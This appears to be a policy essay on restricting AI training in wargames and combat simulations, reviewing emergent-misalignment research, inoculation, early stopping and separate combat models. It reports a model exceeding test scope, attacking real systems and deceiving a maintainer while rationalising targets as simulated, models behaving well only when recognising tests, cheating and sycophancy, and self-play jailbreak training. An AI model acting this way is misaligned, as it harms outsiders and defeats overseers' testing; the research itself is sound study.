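Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for the harmless examples that push hardest. They took several models that they had deliberately misaligned and measured how surprising each harmless answer was to those models, and how surprising it was to the original model. Leaving out a small correction term, the score of an answer is

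$$s=\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the average surprise per piece of text. An answer with a surprise of 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the original scores 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that a well-behaved model would be much more likely to give. Kaczér and colleagues dropped refusals from the list, because these tended to make the trained model incoherent, and added the best of the rest to four sets of bad examples, at 5% of the data. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

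| Bad examples | Misaligned answers to general questions, no defence | With 5% selected data | Bad answers in the trained subject, no defence | With 5% selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

General misalignment fell by 94% on average, but the model still gave bad answers in the subject it was trained on. A wargame developer would similarly want a model that still fights in the game but shows little misalignment elsewhere. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop is large in all four subjects.

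Other defences interfere more with learning. A penalty for drifting away from the original model also cut misalignment sharply, but it stopped the model from learning a kind of arithmetic in which the signs had swapped meanings. Wargame tactics might be similarly far from what the model already does, so the penalty might block them too. Another method adds an "evil" signal to the model's internal activity during training, so that training does less to create one. It worked well when the model learned by imitation but badly when it learned from rewards. In a test with GRPO on maths problems, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, while the versions with the evil signal ended at 66% or 38%. Mixing in harmless data did not impair learning in that test, but the test did not measure whether mixing prevents misalignment when training uses rewards.

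### What ordinary tests miss

A low score on general questions can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They then asked the usual open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for. Half of the testing used the plain questions. The other half added an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string, which is text in the format of a common programming language. The questions still had nothing to do with code.

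| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Conditional misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training material. A harmless instruction about format that resembles the coding tasks produces answers as broadly bad as those in the original experiments. Some of the effect remained when insecure code made up only 5% of the training mix.

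The reminder doesn't have to be technical. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the person was bored on a fishing trip. It also scored as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer would not have found the problem with that test.

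Mixing in harmless data can increase misalignment. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) replaced four-fifths of a set of cheating examples with harmless ones. Misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% on prompts with the same instruction as the cheating examples.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Let $q$ be the share of its prompts that resemble the training material, $c$ the rate of misaligned answers to those prompts, and $u$ the rate for all others. The overall rate is

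$$qc+(1-q)u.$$

For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, $c$ is 22.3% and $u$ is close to zero. If one prompt in a thousand resembles the training material, about 0.02% of answers are misaligned, compared with about 20% for a model trained only on insecure code. If one prompt in ten does, the rate is 2.2%, and if all of them do, it is 22.3%. A tester who uses only plain questions will see almost no misaligned answers in any of these cases.

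An office assistant that once trained on wargames might be near the low end. A model that advises a headquarters during a war would be near the high end, because its daily work resembles its training. If wargames have this kind of effect, mixing would protect people who use a model for everyday requests, such as recipes, but would do little to protect people who live near a military target.

### Harmless training afterwards

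A developer could instead train on the wargame first and then try to repair the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but with the Python format the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%, about ten times as high.

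The 0.41% rate is about one answer in 250, far below the 22.3% that remained after mixing. Dubiński and colleagues still treat it as a failure to remove the problem, which is strictly correct because the original GPT-4o scored zero. On this evidence, training on harmless data afterwards works much better than mixing it in, although the two experiments used different amounts of it.

A less encouraging result bears more directly on wargames. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, in a setup close to the one Anthropic uses for its products. Dubiński and colleagues report that in that study, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training seems to have worked mainly in the kind of situation it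 covered. A developer trying to correct a wargame-trained model would probably need harmless data about crises and military planning, including situations in which the right move is to hold fire.

Later training can also strengthen a bad habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by keeping an answer only if the model gives it in several formats. Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had given specific faults. The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and cheating but increased sycophancy, such as telling users they are right. They expect such training to weaken behaviour that changes with the wording of a prompt and to strengthen behaviour that is stable. If they are right, it could strengthen a preference for escalation that appeared in every version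 of a crisis.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is requested or allowed. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced it in separate papers in 2025. If a prompt asks for insecure code and the model writes some, the prompt already explains the answer, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. In a wargame, developers might tell the model that this is a simulation and that deceiving the other side is part of the exercise. They then leave the instruction out when they release the model.

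Tan and colleagues' version told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that this prompt reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Kaczér and colleagues found that a similar prompt removed only a third to a half of the general misalignment in their 7-billion-parameter model, but worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model.

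Inoculation again works less well when a later prompt resembles the training. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "evil assistant" instruction while training it to write insecure code. Afterwards, even a harmless instruction such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, though it didn't do so in the original model or in one trained with secure code.

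Another experiment trained models on questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). Without inoculation, the trained model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format used in training. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which largely suppressed the claim in nine of them. But when the instruction appeared again in testing, those nine made the claim almost every time. Many also made it when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A differently worded inoculation prompt had much narrower triggers, so the outcome depends on details whose effects nobody can yet predict. If the inoculation prompt for a wargame says "this is a wargame", a later message saying "this is not a wargame" might also trigger the behaviour that the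 prompt was meant to suppress.

The findings also weaken the argument that permission makes training on games fairly safe. In Betley and colleagues' original study, the model that wrote insecure code for a teacher did not become broadly misaligned. But when Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data with a prompt that mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A Werewolf player also has permission to lie. The model in He and colleagues' study became more evasive in dialogues where it had something to hide, as it does in the game, and this similarity may have been enough to trigger the evasiveness.

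Inoculation can leave less misalignment when a model is trained on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set. When tested with the prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on a model's own outputs also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek's rate fell further when the training data included written reasoning, from 18.4% in an earlier run without it to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning kept repeating that the user had asked for a wrong answer.

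Inoculation should work relatively well for reinforcement learning on a wargame, because the training would use the model's own outputs and usually its reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But they left the inoculation prompt out of their tests. Dubiński and colleagues included it in theirs but did no reinforcement learning. This evidence therefore doesn't show how a model trained with reinforcement learning behaves on prompts like those used in training, which is what matters for a combat model.

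### Stopping early

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests a simpler remedy. It trained 12 open models on insecure code, saved copies during training, and compared each copy with a version trained on secure code. The models had to finish sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code answered "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

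Seven training runs, on five of the models, produced misalignment, which appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven, a developer could have stopped training at a copy that had at least 90% of the skill and no statistically significant misalignment. The average skill kept across all seven was 93%. OpenAI's service doesn't give customers the intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

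The safe stopping point varies from run to run. The last safe copy of the model came at step 8 of 40 in one run and step 36 in another, and for one Qwen model it moved from step 24 to step 12 when only the random seed changed. So a developer has to test the model throughout every run, with a test sensitive enough to detect when it stops being safe.

Early stopping failed when the task was close to the harm being measured. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and none could learn 90% of it without becoming misaligned. Deceiving or killing simulated people is presumably closer to giving reckless medical advice than to writing code with security holes, so early stopping looks like a weak remedy for the environments a restriction would cover.

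The party games fit this pattern. About two-thirds of the rise in partial lies happened in the first 180 updates, before He and colleagues' model began to overfit. The model's evasiveness therefore seems to have developed along with its skill.

Early stopping also does not always remove the misalignment it appears to remove. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the one trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

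### Keeping combat models separate

The remedies so far try to keep two kinds of behaviour apart inside one set of parameters. A developer could instead use two models, training only a copy of the language model on the wargame. The original wouldn't change, so nothing could carry over to its users. A small add-on can take the place of a second complete model. Many of the experiments above trained such an add-on and left the model's own parameters unchanged, so switching it off restores the original exactly.

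Narrow policies like AGAMOTTO's are already separate from general-purpose models. Separation is more burdensome when the task needs language and general knowledge, because the developer has to maintain a second general-purpose model and can't use the wargame to improve the first.

The separation can also fail through training data, because developers often train one model on text that another has written, and traits can pass between models through text that doesn't show them. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They mixed these with 100,000 lists from the same model without the German instruction, and trained a fresh copy on the mixture. The copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise, even though none of the lists contained any German. Lists written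 by a misaligned model passed on misalignment in a similar way.

This hidden transfer occurs only between models built from the same base model. A laboratory that used its combat model to write maths exercises for a chatbot with the same base might therefore pass on the combat model's other traits, even if a filter had removed every mention of war. Using a different base for the combat model would prevent this. Keeping its outputs out of other models' training data would be safer still, because text that openly shows a bad habit can teach that habit to any model.

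Separation protects the chatbot's users, but the combat model may still behave badly in its own job. If it is a language model, officers will also use it for other tasks, such as summarising casualty reports, and its behaviour outside the game will matter again.

### Whether a model can tell a simulation from reality

All the remedies that use a single model assume that it will treat the simulated war differently from a real one. The model must therefore both recognise the difference and act on it. An accident during a test in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to examine both.

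The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could attack a practice network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to tamper with a real software project and deceive its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and it had already noted in August that the public doesn't get models under these conditions. The test didn't change the model's parameters, so it offers no direct evidence about what training on wargames does.

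During the attack, the model described its target as a simulated persona. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the model just before the attack with an edited summary of its earlier work, and used software to simulate everything that followed. The edits inserted as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

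The attack rate didn't fall, and even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 went ahead in every sample while working on the task. Yet when it was questioned directly, about four edits were enough that most of its answers correctly stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit order had more effect than the facts did. When the summary also included an order not to attack, the model attacked in three of 25 samples. That is a big improvement, but the rate is still too high to be reassuring, and someone must foresee the attack to write the order.

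Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every kind that appeared favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file meant for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers suspect that the cause is training that favours finishing the task, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a wargame that rewards only victory could encourage the same kind of reasoning.

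In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of samples, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% or 8%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less. These three also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may be better behaved or just better at noticing tests.

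To contain the effects of this training, a model must be able to tell simulations from reality, so that it fights only in simulations. But safety tests are also simulations, and a model that recognises them may behave well only during tests. As the model gets better at telling the two apart, its test results become weaker evidence that containment has worked.

Developers can also give the model wrong information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. A model that had learned to hold back only in the real world would have had permission to attack, based on what the testers told it.

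Wargames are even harder for a model to distinguish from real situations, because their designers try to make them realistic. Each time Smack's experts correct an unrealistic detail, the simulator provides better training, but the model has one less cue that it is in a simulation.

### What the remedies leave behind

Training a separate model for combat offers ordinary users the most dependable protection, provided its outputs stay out of other models' training data. Later training on harmless examples also reduces the risk, at least for a model first trained on bad examples. It lowered the rate of bad answers even on prompts that resembled those bad examples. Inoculation probably reduces the risk when a model learns from its own outputs and reasoning. Early stopping helps when the task is far removed from harm, but most of the environments at issue here are not.

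Mixing harmless data into training greatly reduces misbehaviour in everyday use, but cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour on code-like prompts only from 25.0% to 22.3%. Mixing is therefore the remedy most likely to falsely reassure developers. Inoculation has the same problem when the training examples come from another model. A developer who relied on either method for a system that will advise on real wars would have to test it on crises that closely resemble its wargames, and would still not know whether the system had recognised the test.

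## The arguments for a restriction and the uses it would cost

Developers who can't tell whether they have contained the effects of combat training could leave it out. Some people favour this because they fear what the training will incline the model to do. Others would restrict the training even if it didn't affect the model's behaviour in other settings, because it produces better weapons or because they think it is wrong to reward a machine for killing people. These arguments often appear together, but each supports a different rule, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

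### The disposition argument

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the most detailed version of the argument that training models to defeat or harm humans makes them inclined to harm people, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The argument needs four premises.

1. *Rewarding a model for beating others can make it want to harm them.* Suppose a move costs the model 1 point and its opponent 3. A model scored on its own points loses 1 by making the move, while a model scored on its lead gains 2. Macé and colleagues think that a model selected on its lead might come to value the opponent's loss in itself. But the score depends only on what the model does. A model that harms its opponent purely as a means of winning scores just as well as a spiteful one, so the reward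 gives training no reason to prefer spite. It gives no reason to prefer the other motive either, and "hurt the other side" may be simpler to learn than a calculation of when hurting pays. Nobody knows which of the two large models tend to learn.

2. *The inclination appears outside the training environment.* This is the weakest premise on present evidence, because nobody has tested it with simulated killing and the results for related rewards are mixed. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents trying only to win drifted towards deception, and that their deceptive strategies worked in nine unfamiliar settings, but those settings were competitive too. *Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warns against training leading models for autonomous weapons. Its own small experiment gives that warning little support. A model fine-tuned on 3,000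 examples of rash autonomous action gave no misaligned answers, and only one fine-tuned on flagrant disregard for privacy gave many (11.25%, against 0.25% for the original). None of the examples involved weapons. A commenter under *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, on the same forum, relies on ignorance instead: researchers understand the causes of misalignment too poorly to be confident that teaching AI to help kill people is safe. That is a fair reason for caution with a model that millions of people use. However, the same ignorance applies to most of what developers train models on, so the argument still needs a reason to single out killing.

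3. *Developers can't dependably remove the inclination or isolate it.* Keeping a separate combat model protects the public fairly well, but not the army that uses it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on defence, warns that misalignment can arise in training without any adversary's help and may get worse as systems become more capable. An army therefore has selfish reasons to take this premise seriously.

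4. *Leaving the training out would make the model safer.* A restriction would leave in place the tendency to escalate that language models already show in crisis games. Macé and colleagues would answer that removing one source of spite is still worthwhile, because an agent generally acts to preserve its preferences, so an early one could last. They admit that this only helps if developers can predict which motives training produces and which of them survive. They also consider a way it could backfire, since rivals might offer worse deals to an AI that they believe is less spiteful, but they expect this effect to be small.

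This argument supports a rule that covers general-purpose models but exempts AGAMOTTO, because a narrow policy has no general dispositions to corrupt. The rule would also apply well beyond war. Macé and colleagues suggest scoring models on their own performance instead of their performance relative to others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists as an open question whether rewards for relative performance make agents more prone to conflict. If they don't, the case for replacing those games is much weaker.

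### The capability argument

In 2013 Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, to support a campaign against killer robots. He proposed a professional rule for his colleagues: "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans". Russell (2022) explains in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he worries mainly about what people will do with weapons that work, rather than about weapons malfunctioning or turning on their owners. His worry becomes an argument with three premises when applied to training.

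1. *Training against simulated opponents makes systems better at defeating real people.* For games, this is beyond doubt. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes Ataraxos, which played 163 million games against itself and then beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. Stratego players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces, and Ataraxos has a second neural network that estimates them. An army would like to be able to do the same with hidden units. A real enemy doesn't keep to the rules of a board game, though, and a simulator always gets something wrong. But engineers corrected the dogfighting agents well enough for them to fly a real F-16, and a weapon doesn't need to be very reliable. Russell points out that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an army worried about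 failure could send three. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.2^3=99.2\%$.

2. *Somebody will use the skill to do serious harm.* Most of these systems belong to armed forces, which have lawyers and commanders, so one could regulate their use and leave the training alone. However, a trained policy is a file that a thief can copy, and a rule about use does little to restrain a thief. The possible scale of an attack also changes when each weapon no longer needs a human operator. Russell imagines quadcopters that each carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, with a million of them packed into one shipping container.

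3. *Restricting the training would keep the skill out of dangerous hands.* Russell's own account contains the best objection to this. He writes that every component of an autonomous weapon already existed by 2015, and that the software in self-driving cars could already track people. A small drone that finds a person and flies at them needs little training in combat, so a restriction would do least about the weapon he fears most. It would make more difference to dogfighting and campaign planning, where rewards in a simulator produce skills that are hard to get any other way. Even there, some developers could switch to planning algorithms that need no training. The most a supporter can reasonably claim is that a restriction would make advanced combat skill slower and more expensive to acquire.

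A rule based on this argument would cover narrow combat systems as well as general-purpose models. It would include the cyber range, which contains no people, and would treat a wargame with soldiers the same as one with coloured tokens if both taught the same tactics. It would be hard to decide where the rule should stop, because even games that few people would want to license can teach advanced skills. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites an experiment in which agents developed sophisticated tool use just by playing hide-and-seek.

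### The moral argument

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2019 that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Russell also quotes Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, who called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate such decisions to machines. Both men were talking about weapons in use, so extending their objection to training requires further argument.

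1. *A machine should not decide to kill a person.* Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, acknowledges the opposing view that a machine would obey the laws of war better than a soldier because it has no emotions. Frightened and angry soldiers do commit atrocities. Acheson replies that a machine has no mercy either, and would not hesitate or challenge an order. A developer could try to train a machine to refuse unlawful orders, but the commander who wants an atrocity might also be the one who decides what it gets trained to refuse.

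2. *Rewarding a machine for simulated killing is part of the same wrong.* Nobody dies in a simulator, and the points are only numbers in an update. If pretending to kill people were wrong in itself, so would be most war films. A supporter could answer that a film isn't a rehearsal, whereas an army trains a combat system in order to use it. The designer of AGAMOTTO also had to put a price on each soldier's death, and many people would object to anyone writing down an exchange rate for lives. Then again, commanders make such trade-offs whether or not they write them down, and an outsider can at least criticise a number in a file. For someone who accepts machines that kill, this premise has little force.

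3. *Even if the rehearsal is harmless in itself, it makes killing easier.* Acheson argues that armed drones have already lowered the threshold for war, since their operators sit thousands of miles away and face no immediate retaliation, and that AI will lower it further. The obvious reply is that armour and long-range artillery also protect the people who use them. Some supporters of autonomous weapons go further and hope that wars between robot armies will spare soldiers altogether. Russell responds that if this were so, countries could settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. In his view, wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. If soldiers stop dying, then, the deaths that end a war may have to be civilian ones.

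This argument supports restricting training environments by their purpose, and also by their content if the rehearsal is itself wrong. A rule based on purpose would cover a dogfight simulator that scores only angles if its customer wants to shoot down pilots. It would not cover missile defence, which Russell also exempts because its targets are missiles.

The table applies the three arguments to seven training runs. The entries are judgements, and they assume that each argument succeeds.

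| Training run | Disposition | Capability | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGAMOTTO as built | No | Yes | Yes |
| A language model commanding AGAMOTTO's squad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model playing the same battle with tokens, for research | Yes, if competition is the cause | Yes, if the tactics are realistic | No |
| A language model playing Werewolves | Yes | Only if it gets better at deceiving people | Only under a content rule |
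| A narrow system attacking a cyber range | No | Yes | Depends on the customer |
| A bot for a violent video game | No | No | Only under a content rule |
| A narrow system for missile defence | No | No | No |

Only the second row has a plain yes for all three. A coalition that agrees on "restricting killer training" could easily split over the other rows.

### Attackers that make other models safer

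Safety researchers also reward models for defeating opponents. For example, one way to make a language model resist jailbreaks is to train another model to write them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained an attacker and a defender at the same time. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers it. The attacker succeeds if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, and the defender succeeds if it does the opposite. A third model judges the answers by comparing them in pairs. Without the harmless requests, the defender could succeed by refusing everything.

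Paulus and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker learned only to write in the right format and got no reward for successful attacks. A ban on rewarding the attacker would still allow something close to this version. The table shows how often three standard sets of jailbreaks worked on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Set of jailbreaks | Original model | Attacker not rewarded for success | Attacker rewarded for success |
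|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

Training without rewarding the attacker for success produced between 82% and 99% of the improvement, but about twice as many WildJailbreak attacks got through as with the reward. These tests also use fixed sets of prompts, and a defender trained only against a weak attacker might do worse against people who adapt. A Llama model trained with the method complied with only 69.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.8%.

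In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both sides. The paper includes a proof that the defender would be safe if training reached an equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Let $r$ be the defender's reward for an exchange, with harmful answers scoring below zero, and let $v$ be its average reward at equilibrium. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so $v$ is at least 0. The attacker is already using its best prompts, so no other prompt can push the defender's reward below $v$. For any prompt $x$, therefore,

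$$r(x)\ge v\ge 0.$$

"Safe" here means safe according to the model that assigns the rewards, and real training stops well short of equilibrium. Self-play training cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74% to 37%. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, cut it to 51%. Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

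The two teams disagree about whether one model should be both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues use separate models because they think any model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender. In their tests, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded in 41.1% of attempts against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, and in 8.5% of attempts against the Paulus team's model. But Wang, Wang and colleagues also used one model for both roles in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), and they cut the success rate of one automated attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 80.4% to 2.4%.

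These shared models complicate the disposition argument, because training rewarded them for drawing out harmful answers, yet their own answers became safer. This may be because the same training also rewarded them for defending. If so, the other rewards in a training programme matter as much as the presence of a harmful one.

The capability argument, however, applies fully to the attacker. The attacker that Paulus and colleagues trained got harmful answers from the original Qwen for 55.6% of requests when given ten tries at each, and it can be used against any other model. They recommend keeping such attackers in controlled settings. Liu, Jiang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that someone could use their attacks against less secure models.

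### Models built to misbehave

Most of what is known about emergent misalignment comes from models that researchers deliberately made worse. Even the LessWrong post that warns against military training relies on evidence from models its writers trained to give bad advice.

Testing whether rewards for simulated killing affect a model's behavior elsewhere requires training a model with such rewards. If a restriction adopted because of this uncertainty also banned that experiment, it would make the uncertainty permanent. The research carries some risk, since a misaligned model can be leaked or can pass on its traits through text it writes. But a small model that stays in a laboratory is much less dangerous than a product that has the same fault and was never tested for it.

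### Games that improve reasoning, and opponents for people

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on mathematics and other reasoning problems unrelated to the games. The average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests. With self-play on Kuhn poker alone, the model reached 43.4%, while a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model reached 39.7%. Liu, Yu and colleagues found habits in the models' written reasoning that are useful for both the games and the problems, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

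Self-play mattered because the opponent improved along with the model. Models trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its weaknesses. Macé and colleagues' advice to replace zero-sum games is therefore harder to follow, since the replacement would need another way to become more difficult as the model improves. But the loss from giving up these games might be modest. The gain was only 2 points for a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions, and developers have many other ways to teach mathematics. Only a restriction on rewarding defeat would affect these games, since they harm no one.

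AI opponents for human players are harder to exempt under the capability argument, because a good sparring partner has to be good at beating people. Such opponents are spreading in the armed forces. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists wargames for evaluating officers among the new uses of AI, alongside the Marine Corps tournament. Scripted opponents would remain legal under any of the three rules, but officers soon learn to predict them.

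### Military defence

According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the American defence department, now called the Department of War, believes it needs the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees with the department about guardrails but shares much of its reasoning. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he calls using AI to defend democracies existentially important. He considers the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and says that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are too unreliable for them.

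The argument from military necessity is that a country that holds back while its adversary trains will lose, and that the adversary will train. Suppose that each of two rivals values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 1 |
| We train | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by training whatever the other does, so both train and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. With these values, the argument is decisive against one country holding back alone, but it doesn't count against a restriction that binds both, provided that each can check on the other. However, a country that expects to win the race may value "both train" at more than 3, and then it has no reason to sign such a restriction. Russell suspects that this is roughly the American and British position, since both countries want to keep their military superiority.

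One side sometimes shows restraint before others agree to it. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons because he was convinced they would eventually reduce American security, and Britain then helped start negotiations on a treaty. Russell offers this as a precedent. The case also supports opponents of a restriction, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

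How much military use a restriction would rule out depends heavily on which argument it follows. A rule limited to general-purpose models would still allow AGAMOTTO, the dogfighting agents and probably most of Omega. The argument from necessity is therefore strongest against the capability and moral rules, which would cover all of these systems.

A restriction could also leave armies with less reliable weapons rather than fewer. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but the department hasn't accepted. Such work would probably include training in simulated combat. If armies will use these weapons anyway, people near the target are better off if the weapons are well trained.

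The American and British delegations at the UN talks similarly claim that automated targeting can "reduce risks to civilians" by improving speed, precision and accuracy. Russell replies that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons as they now use drones. If an army carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, 200 die. A better system might halve the deaths per strike, but if it also makes strikes so cheap and easy that the army carries out 300, then 300 civilians die. The better system saves lives only if the army carries out fewer than 200 strikes, and that number depends on politics and budgets, while training only lowers the deaths per strike.

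A system also has to learn to spare civilians. AGAMOTTO's reward function doesn't include them, so more training on it would make a squad better at destroying the enemy but no more careful around civilians. An environment that teaches this care has to contain civilians whom the system can kill, so a rule based on what environments contain would ban it.

Someone then has to check whether the trained system actually kills fewer civilians. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk of civilian harm.

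## What existing rules cover and how a restriction could be written

No law appears to restrict a training environment because of what it rewards, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for such a law. Existing rules mostly regulate military weapons and commercial AI models. Some include provisions on training that a restriction could build on.

### The Geneva talks and legal reviews of weapons

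Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to spend two years working out rules that may or may not be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, had wanted binding rules drafted within a year. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

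The decision therefore doesn't restrict anything yet. The work of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which prepared the talks, gives a better idea of what the rules might contain. Most of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, concerns use. For example, armies may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and they should limit where and for how long it operates. Four provisions come closer to training:

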